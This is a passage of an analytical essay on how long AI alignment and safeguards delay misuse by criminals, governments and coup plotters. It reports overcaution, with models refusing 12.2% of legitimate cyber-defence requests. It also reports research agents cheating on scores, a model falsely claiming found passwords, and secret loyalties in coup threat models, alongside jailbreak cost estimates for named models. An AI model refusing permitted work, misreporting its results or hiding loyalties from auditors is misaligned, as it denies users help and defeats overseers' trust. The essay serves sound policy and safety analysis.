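The safeguards on closed models vary widely. FAR.AI, an independent research nonprofit, attacked four leading models under the same conditions and reported the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). For each model, it estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking.

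| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | none found; above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | none found; above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for all fields tested; $24 for hacking alone |

The dollar figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's own software and makes little effort. Without the software he would presumably pay more, while a skilled attacker could find many more ways in. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so the two stronger models may be easier to break than they look. A small criminal gang could afford even $14,000, but that is the least a jailbreak would cost by this method, and nobody knows whether the true cost is slightly higher or a hundred times higher. Converting the estimates from dollars into months would require knowing how quickly an attacker can work before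 the company notices and bans him.

Strong safeguards at one company delay only the misuse of abilities that its less careful rivals don't yet offer. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 156.6, slightly above the 155.3 of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same month. If Gemini's safeguards were as weak in February as they were in July, a malicious user who wanted general ability at that level could have spent less than $300 on Gemini instead of waiting four months for an open-weight model.

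FAR.AI reports that other companies already use known defences against every weakness it found. If the two companies with weaker safeguards adopted these defences, the buffer would again last until an open-weight model became available, at least for most users. Spending on safeguards at one company can therefore make similar spending at another more useful.

### Casual and determined users

Narayanan and colleagues call alignment pointless against anyone with even a small budget, but they credit it with largely solving accidental harm. Before alignment, language models produced bigoted text so readily that companies could hardly offer them to the public. They doubt that alignment can stop deliberate misuse because a determined adversary can pay someone to alter an open-weight model, which doesn't have to be very good to be used for scams and disinformation.

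In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because the harm depends on context it never sees. This would be true even if nobody could break the model's safeguards. For example, a phishing email may just remind someone of a deadline and ask them to click a link, with the trap on the web page behind it. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, a model would have to stop writing emails. Similarly, most of what a bioterrorist would ask concerns ordinary laboratory work. This gives Narayanan and Kapoor a further reason to prefer defences at the target, such as email scanners.

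The argument is strongest where harmful and harmless requests look alike and where modest ability is enough. It is weaker for working attack code against a power grid, which few people have an innocent reason to request, although defenders do need something similar. The point about altered open-weight models also assumes that those models are good enough for the job. Until one is, refusals by the best closed models hinder even a determined criminal with plenty of money.

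Refusals hinder people with little skill even when another route is open. Narayanan and colleagues accept that alignment "raises the bar for the adversary", and note that ordinary people use finished products and lack the time or expertise to set up an open-weight model. FAR.AI expects someone refused by one model to try several others. He may then give up, settle for something less harmful, attract a security team's attention, or find a model whose safeguards he can break. Safeguards can therefore prevent some attacks rather than only delay them, because each refusal is another chance for him to drop out or get caught. How many people drop out is unknown, and one persistent person may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

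Narayanan and colleagues also wrote when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, and their analysis excluded filters that use a separate model. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of investment in several layers of defence. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, has worked on the problem for a decade. According to the introduction to his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he doubted until recently that effective defences were possible. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore count against the claim that any adversary with a small budget can get past a closed model's safeguards. They don't affect the argument about phishing emails, which a model will write without a jailbreak.

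### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. A developer could instead remove it from the training data, for example by deleting papers on how to make a virus more transmissible. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that measures taken at this early stage could be more robust than later alignment, but might make the model less capable in ways that affect legitimate users. For example, a vaccine researcher may need information from the same papers.

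For open-weight models, filtering training data has an advantage over refusal training, because removing a model's refusals doesn't restore knowledge it never learned. An attacker would have to find the missing material and supply it, and someone who could do that needs the model less. Filtering should suit narrow bodies of knowledge, such as the details of particular viruses. It looks less promising for hacking, because a model that understands software well enough to repair it has already learned much of what it needs to attack it.

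How much data filtering lengthens the buffer depends on which developers do it. If only Anthropic filtered its data, the extortionist or the cult could still switch to an open-weight model from a company that hadn't. If the developers of the leading open-weight models filtered theirs, everyone would wait longer for an unguarded equivalent. Those developers may have little reason to do so, since filtering could make their models less capable and most of the benefit would go to other people.

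### Is there a capability worth delaying?

Safeguards delay a catastrophe only if the model could have helped to cause one. On written biology tests, models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting failed experiments, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But someone who wants to make a virus has to do the laboratory work by hand.

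*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether AI helps novices do this. Between June and August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use.

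The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.759). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

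Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The AI models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful gain on the main measure. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also made the work easier in some respects, by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the project into separate tasks, so even success would not have shown that a novice could do the whole project alone.

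The gap between written tests and laboratory work was wide. In an account of the trial for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's leaders recalls that a model from early 2025 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold gain from AI. Hong and colleagues' range stops well short of fivefold, which suggests that safeguards against novices had little misuse to delay in this area in mid-2025.

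That finding is more than a year old, and newer evidence comes mostly from work on paper or on computers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, discusses the trial alongside a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. It adds that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions and evaluate the answers. A group like Aum Shinrikyo, which had members with scientific training, may therefore be a greater concern than the average participant in Hong and colleagues' trial.

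Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a smaller trial of more recent models. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's own model, Beam, or Moonshot's Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped them. The sample was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two models is also a poor way to learn how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

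The case for delay is much stronger for hacking, because a model can do the whole job on a computer and the user can check whether the result works. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks in June 2026 and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in turning software flaws into working attacks. Keeping such a model from criminals for even a few months is valuable if defenders find and repair the flaws first.

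Safeguards have already stopped delaying some attacks. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Refusals by closed models can't delay this attack for anyone able to run GLM-5.3, so Firefox's users depend on getting the fixes sooner.

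## Can alignment hold back governments and the people who control the AI?

Unlike the extortionist, a ruler or company leader may be able to decide that a model should serve him. If the model obeys him, he doesn't need to jailbreak it.

How long alignment can delay someone who wants to misuse a model depends on how much of its development they control. A government that rents a model from a foreign company controls only its own requests, but it can often give orders to a developer in its own country. A company's leaders can change the training directly, though they may have to hide the change from their colleagues.

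### Renting a foreign model

A government that uses a foreign company's model faces the same refusals, filters and account monitoring as a criminal, but it has more money and better staff. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes such a case. In mid-September, the company noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. Claude also made errors, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

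Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and warned the organisations affected. Monitoring stopped the hackers where refusals had failed, but only after some of the break-ins. Anthropic is the only first-hand source for the campaign, so outsiders can't easily check its estimate of how much of the work Claude did.

The hackers could have opened new accounts or moved to another model. Open-weight models were then at most ten months behind closed ones at hacking by AISI's measure, so even if the group had lost access to every closed model, it would probably have had an unmonitored substitute within a year. Governments may have almost no wait for a model they can use for everyday repression, because sorting citizens' messages by political opinion doesn't take the best model available, and they can run an older open-weight model on their own computers.

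### Giving orders to a developer at home

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment researchers, themselves included, are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit. Much of their evidence comes from China, where rules in force since August 2023 require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values". Chinese companies filter politically unwelcome material out of the training data. The regulator reportedly also makes them prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A final filter can remove an answer while the user watches. Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal.

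Developers elsewhere use the same methods to withhold bomb-making instructions, and private owners can use them to promote their own politics. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model. Its tone soon changed, apparently because of a new system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation. Some of these changes also led Grok to praise Hitler, so a quick way of steering a model can have effects its owner didn't plan.

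Censorship can also spread without anyone ordering it. Western models withhold some information when people ask in Simplified Chinese, because much of the Chinese text available for training has already been censored. Ball and Hackemann add that a company selling worldwide may apply the strictest country's rules to everyone, because making a separate version for each country costs more.

This evidence shows that governments and owners use alignment methods to control information. It doesn't measure how much censorship alignment research has added. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can simply ban foreign models, as China has done. Unlike a ban, alignment gives the government a fluent chatbot that answers most questions well and slants the rest. The paper also reports one libertarian view that jailbreaks are a safeguard for freedom, like the VPNs people use to get around internet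 censorship.

Ball and Hackemann still don't want alignment research to stop. They argue that criminals and terrorists could use models much more easily without safeguards, and they cite reports of people driven to suicide after using badly aligned chatbots. They also expect misalignment to become more dangerous as AI systems act with less human oversight. Instead, they propose tests that can reveal, without the developer's help, what a model suppresses, a variety of competing models, and researchers who write honestly about how others could misuse their work. These proposals help people who are free to choose another model, but a government that controls the network can block the alternatives. Ball and Hackemann concede that nobody has yet worked out what to do when the state is the malicious actor.

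Alignment can delay the moment when a developer's model starts to serve the government's purposes. The paper's comparison of methods gives a rough idea of how long that takes. A company can rewrite a system prompt at once and at almost no cost. Retraining a finished model takes moderate resources, while training a new one on different data takes a great deal of computing and expertise. Retraining is enough to remove refusals, so if the developer obeys, refusals will probably delay a government by weeks rather than years.

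### The dispute between Anthropic and the US military

A developer may also refuse a government's demands. Anthropic demanded assurances that the US military wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons, and the government rejected any restrictions, as Metz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The military had been using Claude since 2024. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the military has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute is therefore about who sets the limits, and isn't evidence that the military was planning any misuse.

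On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain. They ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The court called the government's record of its reasons "slim". In August it ruled that the government had misapplied one supply-chain statute and unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. Under the ruling, the military can still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

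On 25 September Anthropic lost in the other court, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which upheld a separate designation under a different statute by two votes to one. The majority read the statute as covering suppliers with no hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought it required malice. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the government to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

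According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority also considered the way Anthropic trains Claude a risk, because it could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. That reasoning applies to the refusals built into a model as well as to contract terms, and those refusals are the part of alignment that might hold back a government with bad intentions.

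On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

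The military gave itself until 30 September, nearly seven months after the designation, to stop using Anthropic's products. That roughly indicates how long a government may need to remove a model it already depends on. It would need less time to start a new surveillance programme with a different supplier. Early in the dispute, the blogger tetraspace wrote in *Alignment to Evil* that OpenAI, xAI and Google seemed to have given in to the military. If so, Anthropic's limits alone would hardly have delayed a government that wanted to spy on its citizens.

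Refusing openly drew the public and two courts into the argument, which a quiet change to the model would not have done. But Anthropic says the exclusion that followed has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). Other developers may conclude that they should train models for the military to refuse less.

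### Secret loyalties

A leader who can't give such orders openly might change a model in secret. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Coups have always needed many soldiers and officials to follow the plotters' orders and keep the state running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do this work, the plotters would need far fewer people.

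Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. The heads of a state or company could replace their staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. They could give AI systems secret loyalties, so that the systems behave normally in tests but serve the plotters when needed. Or they could keep the most powerful systems to themselves, which would give them an advantage in strategy, hacking or weapons design. If AI systems help to build their successors, a secretly loyal system could also pass its loyalty on to the next one.

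Alignment research could delay this kind of plot more than the other kinds of authoritarian use, because the plotter has to avoid discovery. Auditors can search a model for hidden loyalties, much as they search for hidden triggers. A company can require several people to approve any change to training and train the models that help with its research to report suspicious changes. An insider would then have to recruit accomplices or learn to deceive the auditors, and either could take years. This protection disappears if he gains open control of the company, because he can then dismiss the auditors.

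Like a ruler, a person plotting a coup may also fear losing control of his AI. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that such a plotter would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because he would have to trust his AI systems and couldn't easily use people to control them.

### Refusing unlawful orders

Soldiers and officials can refuse unlawful orders, and training AI systems to do the same is one way to restore that check. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Law-Following AI*, which contrasts such systems with "AI henchmen" that obey their principals even when that means breaking the law. A human henchman may hesitate for fear of prison, but an AI system has no such fear, so its designers would have to give it another reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues are especially worried about henchmen in government,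 where they could carry out orders that human officials would reject.

Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules that stop AI systems from assisting coups, and to apply those rules to military systems and the systems companies use internally. They also recommend audits for secret loyalties, strong security around the models, and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent bodies so that no one group has exclusive access.

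Both proposals are vulnerable to a ruler who can retrain the model or change the law. Suppose a president wants an AI system to compile lists of opposition supporters for arrest, which the law forbids. Suppose also, with invented figures, that engineers could retrain the system in two weeks, the government could replace it with another company's in seven months, and parliament could change the law in eighteen months.

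| Conditions | The president's quickest route | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers obey him | Retrain the system | 2 weeks |
| The engineers refuse | Buy a system that follows any order | 7 months |
| The engineers refuse, and every supplier's system follows the law | Change the law | 18 months |

The same training therefore delays misuse for very different lengths of time, depending on what the engineers and other suppliers do. A law-following system leaves the president only the options that need other people's help, and those people hold him back. If a dozen engineers are enough to retrain the system, he needs only their cooperation, whereas thousands of officials might once have refused. Requiring several independent groups to approve any retraining would increase the number of people who could refuse, as long as the president couldn't replace them.

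If the president can legislate by emergency decree, the law might change overnight, and a system that follows current law would then compile the lists. A system trained to refuse any help with an illegitimate seizure of power could still decline, because its rule doesn't depend on current law. But someone has to decide what counts as illegitimate, and many elected leaders have entrenched themselves through a series of legal steps. The rule won't restrain a government for long if the government decides, but if the developer decides, a private company has a veto over a government, which is close to what President Trump accused Anthropic of wanting.

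Such rules probably work best against a plotter who doesn't yet hold power, such as a general or company executive who can neither change the law nor openly order retraining. They are weaker against an elected leader who gradually takes control of the courts and legislature, and weakest against an established dictator, who controls the law and the developers. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments accept such limits on their own AI systems while courts and legislatures can still enforce them.

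### Will the first AGIs take orders?

Developers may not build systems that refuse their own leaders. The alignment researcher Seth Herd thinks the first AGIs will probably be aligned to take orders. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), he argues that a developer who aims for obedience avoids the hard problem of specifying human values precisely, and can ask the system to help find its own flaws. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he adds that the people in charge of AGI projects have a motive to choose obedience, because they like power and prefer their own values to those of humanity as a whole.

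Herd fears that human extinction or a permanent dystopia could follow once many people have obedient AGIs. In his scenario, AGIs will soon be able to improve themselves. An owner could order one to hide, build up its abilities and a robot workforce, and then attack. Every other owner could do the same, and whoever attacks first probably wins. Decent people would hesitate to order mass destruction, so the first attacker would tend to be one of the worst owners.

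The first group to build an AGI could try to prevent this by using it to stop everyone else from building one. If AI improves fairly slowly, the group would have to sabotage rival projects and monitor the world for new ones, which could fail or lead to nuclear war. In his original post, Herd expected the group not to try. Two days later, after discussion with readers, he wrote that the danger seemed so obvious that the first groups would probably try.

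One reader found a contradiction in the argument. A winning first attack would also stop everyone else from building AGI, so such an attack can't be easy for a villain and too hard for a well-meaning group. Herd replied that a successful attack can still be bloody, and that villains mind this less. His answer removes the contradiction, but the scenario still depends on the claim that AGI favours attackers over defenders, which he supports with plausible stories but no measurements. He also notes that the world has so far survived a similar standoff with nuclear weapons, though only nine states have them.

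In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (May 2025), Herd considered instruction-following more likely than before but harder to achieve. A system whose goal is to follow its latest instruction has a reason to resist any change to that instruction, including an order to stop. Developers also mix obedience with other aims, such as refusing harmful requests, and Herd worries about how a system with a memory would settle conflicts between these aims. He still thinks obedience may be the best realistic choice for a first AGI, and would use it to work out how to align later systems with human values.

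Herd hopes that governments will take control of AGI early and that the United States and China will agree to stop it from spreading, so that few people control AGIs. He thinks a handful of governments with very powerful AI could coexist for a while, though not indefinitely. His plan would keep obedient AGIs away from most villains but give them to rulers. If Herd is right about obedience, these AGIs would have little training in refusing the rulers' orders.

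### Capture after a shutdown

tetraspace takes this worry further, to a world that has stopped the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Governments would probably have to organise such a shutdown, so governments would also set the terms for ending it. The time gained could go into a careful project to solve alignment, but an authoritarian with an army and police could take the project over and align the result to himself. She thinks that could be worse than extinction.

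A dictator might be too incompetent to bring about this outcome. If he fires people for bringing bad news, he is unlikely to solve a precise technical problem like alignment, so his superintelligence might kill everyone, including him. But tetraspace doesn't rely on dictators being incompetent. Stalin promoted the crank biologist Lysenko and failed to increase harvests, yet he also hired nuclear physicists and got an atomic bomb. Well-meaning experts might even work for a dictator because they fear that someone less competent would otherwise take the job and destroy the world.

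tetraspace considers whether supporters of a shutdown should insist on excluding authoritarians from the start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a shutdown, apparently prefers not to add that condition because it would shrink the coalition. She accepts this because a shutdown would need the Chinese Communist Party's cooperation. She would leave the struggle over who controls a later project to the people alive at the time, and offers no mechanism to keep authoritarians out.

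## What does the delay bought by alignment cost?

Safeguards can keep the best models' hacking abilities from malicious users for roughly four to seven months. Companies spend researchers' time and computing to get this delay, and the safeguards block some customers from getting help they were entitled to. Alignment may also have a larger drawback if it brings dangerous AI closer by making AI easier to sell.

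### Research

Harpaz roughly guesses that safety work at the leading companies costs billions of dollars. This estimate is hard to improve because the same researchers may spend one week on jailbreaks and the next on models that might deceive their developers.

Wages give a rough idea of the cost. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report paying human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, a hundred researchers each working an assumed 1,800 hours a year would cost $27 million a year, not counting chips.

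Their study suggests that part of this work could soon cost far less. They built AI agents that do alignment research for about $4 an hour in model fees. Each agent reads the literature, proposes a way to retrain a small model and writes the proposal up. A monitoring model checks the code, the agent trains the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scores the result:

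share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

Five agents at a time worked for up to 48 hours on one of ten faults, which included giving in to jailbreaks, lying under pressure and flattering the user. A method that raised a model's resistance to jailbreaks from 60% to 80% would close half the gap to 100%.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven of the faults they covered, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. At the rates above, five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960 in fees, while one researcher's eight hours would cost $1,200.

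The contest favoured the agents. The researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. Two of the three work at Anthropic, which sells the model behind the agents. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

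Cheap research can also contain errors that nobody catches. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that training agents to please human reviewers leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Physicists can usually correct a bad result with a later experiment, but a developer that wrongly concludes its next model has no hidden aims may release it before anyone finds the error.

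That danger applies mostly to takeover. Testers can check a model's resistance to jailbreaks fairly directly by attacking it, but a model with hidden aims might behave well in every test. So automation should lower the cost of delaying misuse before it lowers the cost of preventing takeover.

### Filters

Filters require extra computing for every conversation. The first prototype described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing. The improved version in the full paper of the same name still raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

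The next version, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes, needed much less compute. It works in two stages. First, a simple program checks the model's internal activity, which the model already computes, for signs of a harmful exchange. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger filter that reads both the request and the answer. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the first stage can be crude without annoying users.

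| | 2025 filters | Next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% | 0.05% |

At these percentages, a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models would pay $237 million for the first filters and about $10 million for their successors. The paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the new design uses one-fortieth as much computing as a single filter that reads every exchange in full.

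All these figures come from Anthropic, which measured the old and new filters on different traffic. The filters also deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few customers ask about. Hacking is harder to filter because programmers routinely discuss security flaws.

### Refusing defenders

AI models can refuse few requests on average but still often refuse the people who most need help. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports a study by the AI company Scale of 2,390 real exchanges between AI models and students in a US cyber-defence competition. The students were defending live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them outright.

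| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Reading activity logs | 0% |

Vocabulary was the strongest predictor of refusal. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. Students who explained that they had permission were also refused more often. Removing these explanations lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%, perhaps because a claim of permission suggests that the task is dangerous.

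Campbell's claim that attackers face no equivalent constraint goes too far. Attackers who use the same model meet the same refusals, and they can lie about having permission. The study shows that the models often refused legitimate users, but it included no attackers, so it can't show how many of them the refusals would have stopped.

These refusals can cancel the benefit of the delay. Suppose the safeguards keep the extortionist away from a flaw in the power grid for four months, and the grid's engineers need three months to repair it with a model's help or five without. If the model refuses everyone, he reaches the flaw a month before they finish. If it helps the engineers, they finish with a month to spare. Campbell proposes building authorisation into the system, so that the model doesn't have to judge a claim typed into a prompt. This would require checking customers' identities, which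 costs money and reduces their privacy.

### Paying for every model

Some of these costs recur:

yearly cost = research + (cost of training and testing each model × number of models) + filters + help that legitimate users lose

Developers can share research, but each has to train and test its own models. Bowkis and colleagues describe a research programme that starts again with every generation of models, because evidence that one model is safe doesn't establish that a more capable successor is. The extortionist can also switch to a developer that hasn't done this work.

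Retraining may become a small part of the cost of alignment. The agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents used to develop them. In a separate test, twelve agents spent a week reducing all ten faults together in an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters. At $4 an hour each, their fees came to about $8,000, plus the cost of the chips. Another agent retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples, and the retrained model scored nearly as well as the released one on the ten faults. Chen and colleagues caution that this result provides little evidence about the model's alignment in general.

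Repeated spending doesn't make the delay grow. If a company spends $100 million a year on safeguards that keep criminals four months behind, then after three years it has spent $300 million and the criminals are still four months behind, though the model they trail is better. If the company stops paying, its next model has no protection.

### Does alignment bring dangerous AI closer?

Nielsen objects to alignment because of a cost that does not appear in any company's accounts. His premise is that deep knowledge of nature serves both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. Tools for designing viruses could help deliver gene therapies, but they could also help someone make a pandemic virus, since both must enter human cells and avoid the immune system.

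Nielsen then takes up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that there might be some technology that would almost inevitably devastate civilisation if people discovered it. Bostrom allows for a technology that is expensive and difficult, but Nielsen worries about a more extreme case, a "recipe for ruin" cheap and easy enough for a small group to use. His candidates include engineered viruses and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria. Nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists, but superintelligent AI would search for new technologies much faster than people have.

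He uses fire as an example of how a small cause can do great damage. Anyone can start a fire for free, yet in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on protection from fire and still lost $55 billion to it.

Nielsen doesn't think guardrails on AI models can keep such discoveries from spreading. Developers of an unrestricted model have a fixed target in the facts of nature, while a guarded model depends on changing opinions about which truths are too dangerous to share. Armies will want unrestricted models, and so will companies with respectable reasons, such as makers of gene therapies.

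Guardrails can also be easy to remove. Evo 2, discussed in Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026), is an open model trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life, and the model was very poor at generating viruses that infect people. Nielsen thinks anyone could give it that ability by training it on the missing viruses. He didn't test this, but the developers warned that further training might defeat this safeguard. In 2023 the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model to be much more helpful with pandemic viruses.

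Both examples involve models that anyone can download. A closed model's guardrails can last longer, and Nielsen allows that technical alignment may mean dangerous capabilities are "briefly delayed".

Finally, alignment helps companies sell AI. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which soon learned racial slurs from its users and embarrassed the company. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience, and its success drew enormous sums into AI. Nielsen calls safety that companies provide because it helps them sell "market-supplied safety". It speeds up AI, and therefore the discovery of dangerous technologies, without making the world better able to survive them.

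Nielsen isn't against controlling AI. In a postscript he compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which is necessary, though a swimmer who trains only his arms will become a worse swimmer. His alternatives include governance, outside defences and slowing AI down. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes the related idea of holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make people safer.

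If he is right, the speed-up has to come off the delay:

change in the date of an attack = added delay − time by which alignment brings the capability forward

Suppose alignment brings a hacking ability forward by three months and then keeps it from criminals for four months. Criminals get it one month later than they would have without alignment. If alignment brought the ability forward by six months, they would get it two months earlier. In both cases, defenders would have four months' warning but less time to prepare before the ability appeared.

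### How big is the speed-up?

Paul Christiano, who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended that work in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He thought companies could have made chatbots nearly as useful by training them to imitate good answers, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. He also expected safety researchers to contribute little to overall progress, since they were few and weren't trying to speed it up.

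Slower growth later might offset some of the speed-up. If AI had remained awkward to use, people would have underestimated it for longer and invested less. Investment would then have risen more suddenly once they noticed what AI could do, leaving less time to adapt. Christiano also thought that most useful safety work would happen once systems came close to being dangerous, so slowing the earlier years would help less than it seemed.

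In the comments on the post, a critic argued that feedback training was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's effect was like adding $10 billion to research on AI capabilities. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. The critic also pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which seemed to have had ordinary supervised training and behaved too badly to be a viable product. That comparison relied on someone's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Others thought people liked ChatGPT because it was free and easy to use.

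The two sides disagreed less about numbers than about principle. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion. A participant defending Christiano's position replied that an extra $10 billion would be 2–5% of that total, which might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Not releasing ChatGPT at all might have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic thought money drawn in by ChatGPT could speed up AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI.

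Even a speed-up of five times two weeks would be only ten weeks, so a four-month delay would still leave criminals worse off. But these figures are guesses about one technique and one product. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, which a calculation based on investment would leave out. Later techniques may have added to the speed-up. Nielsen calls Christiano's essay "thoughtful but unconvincing".

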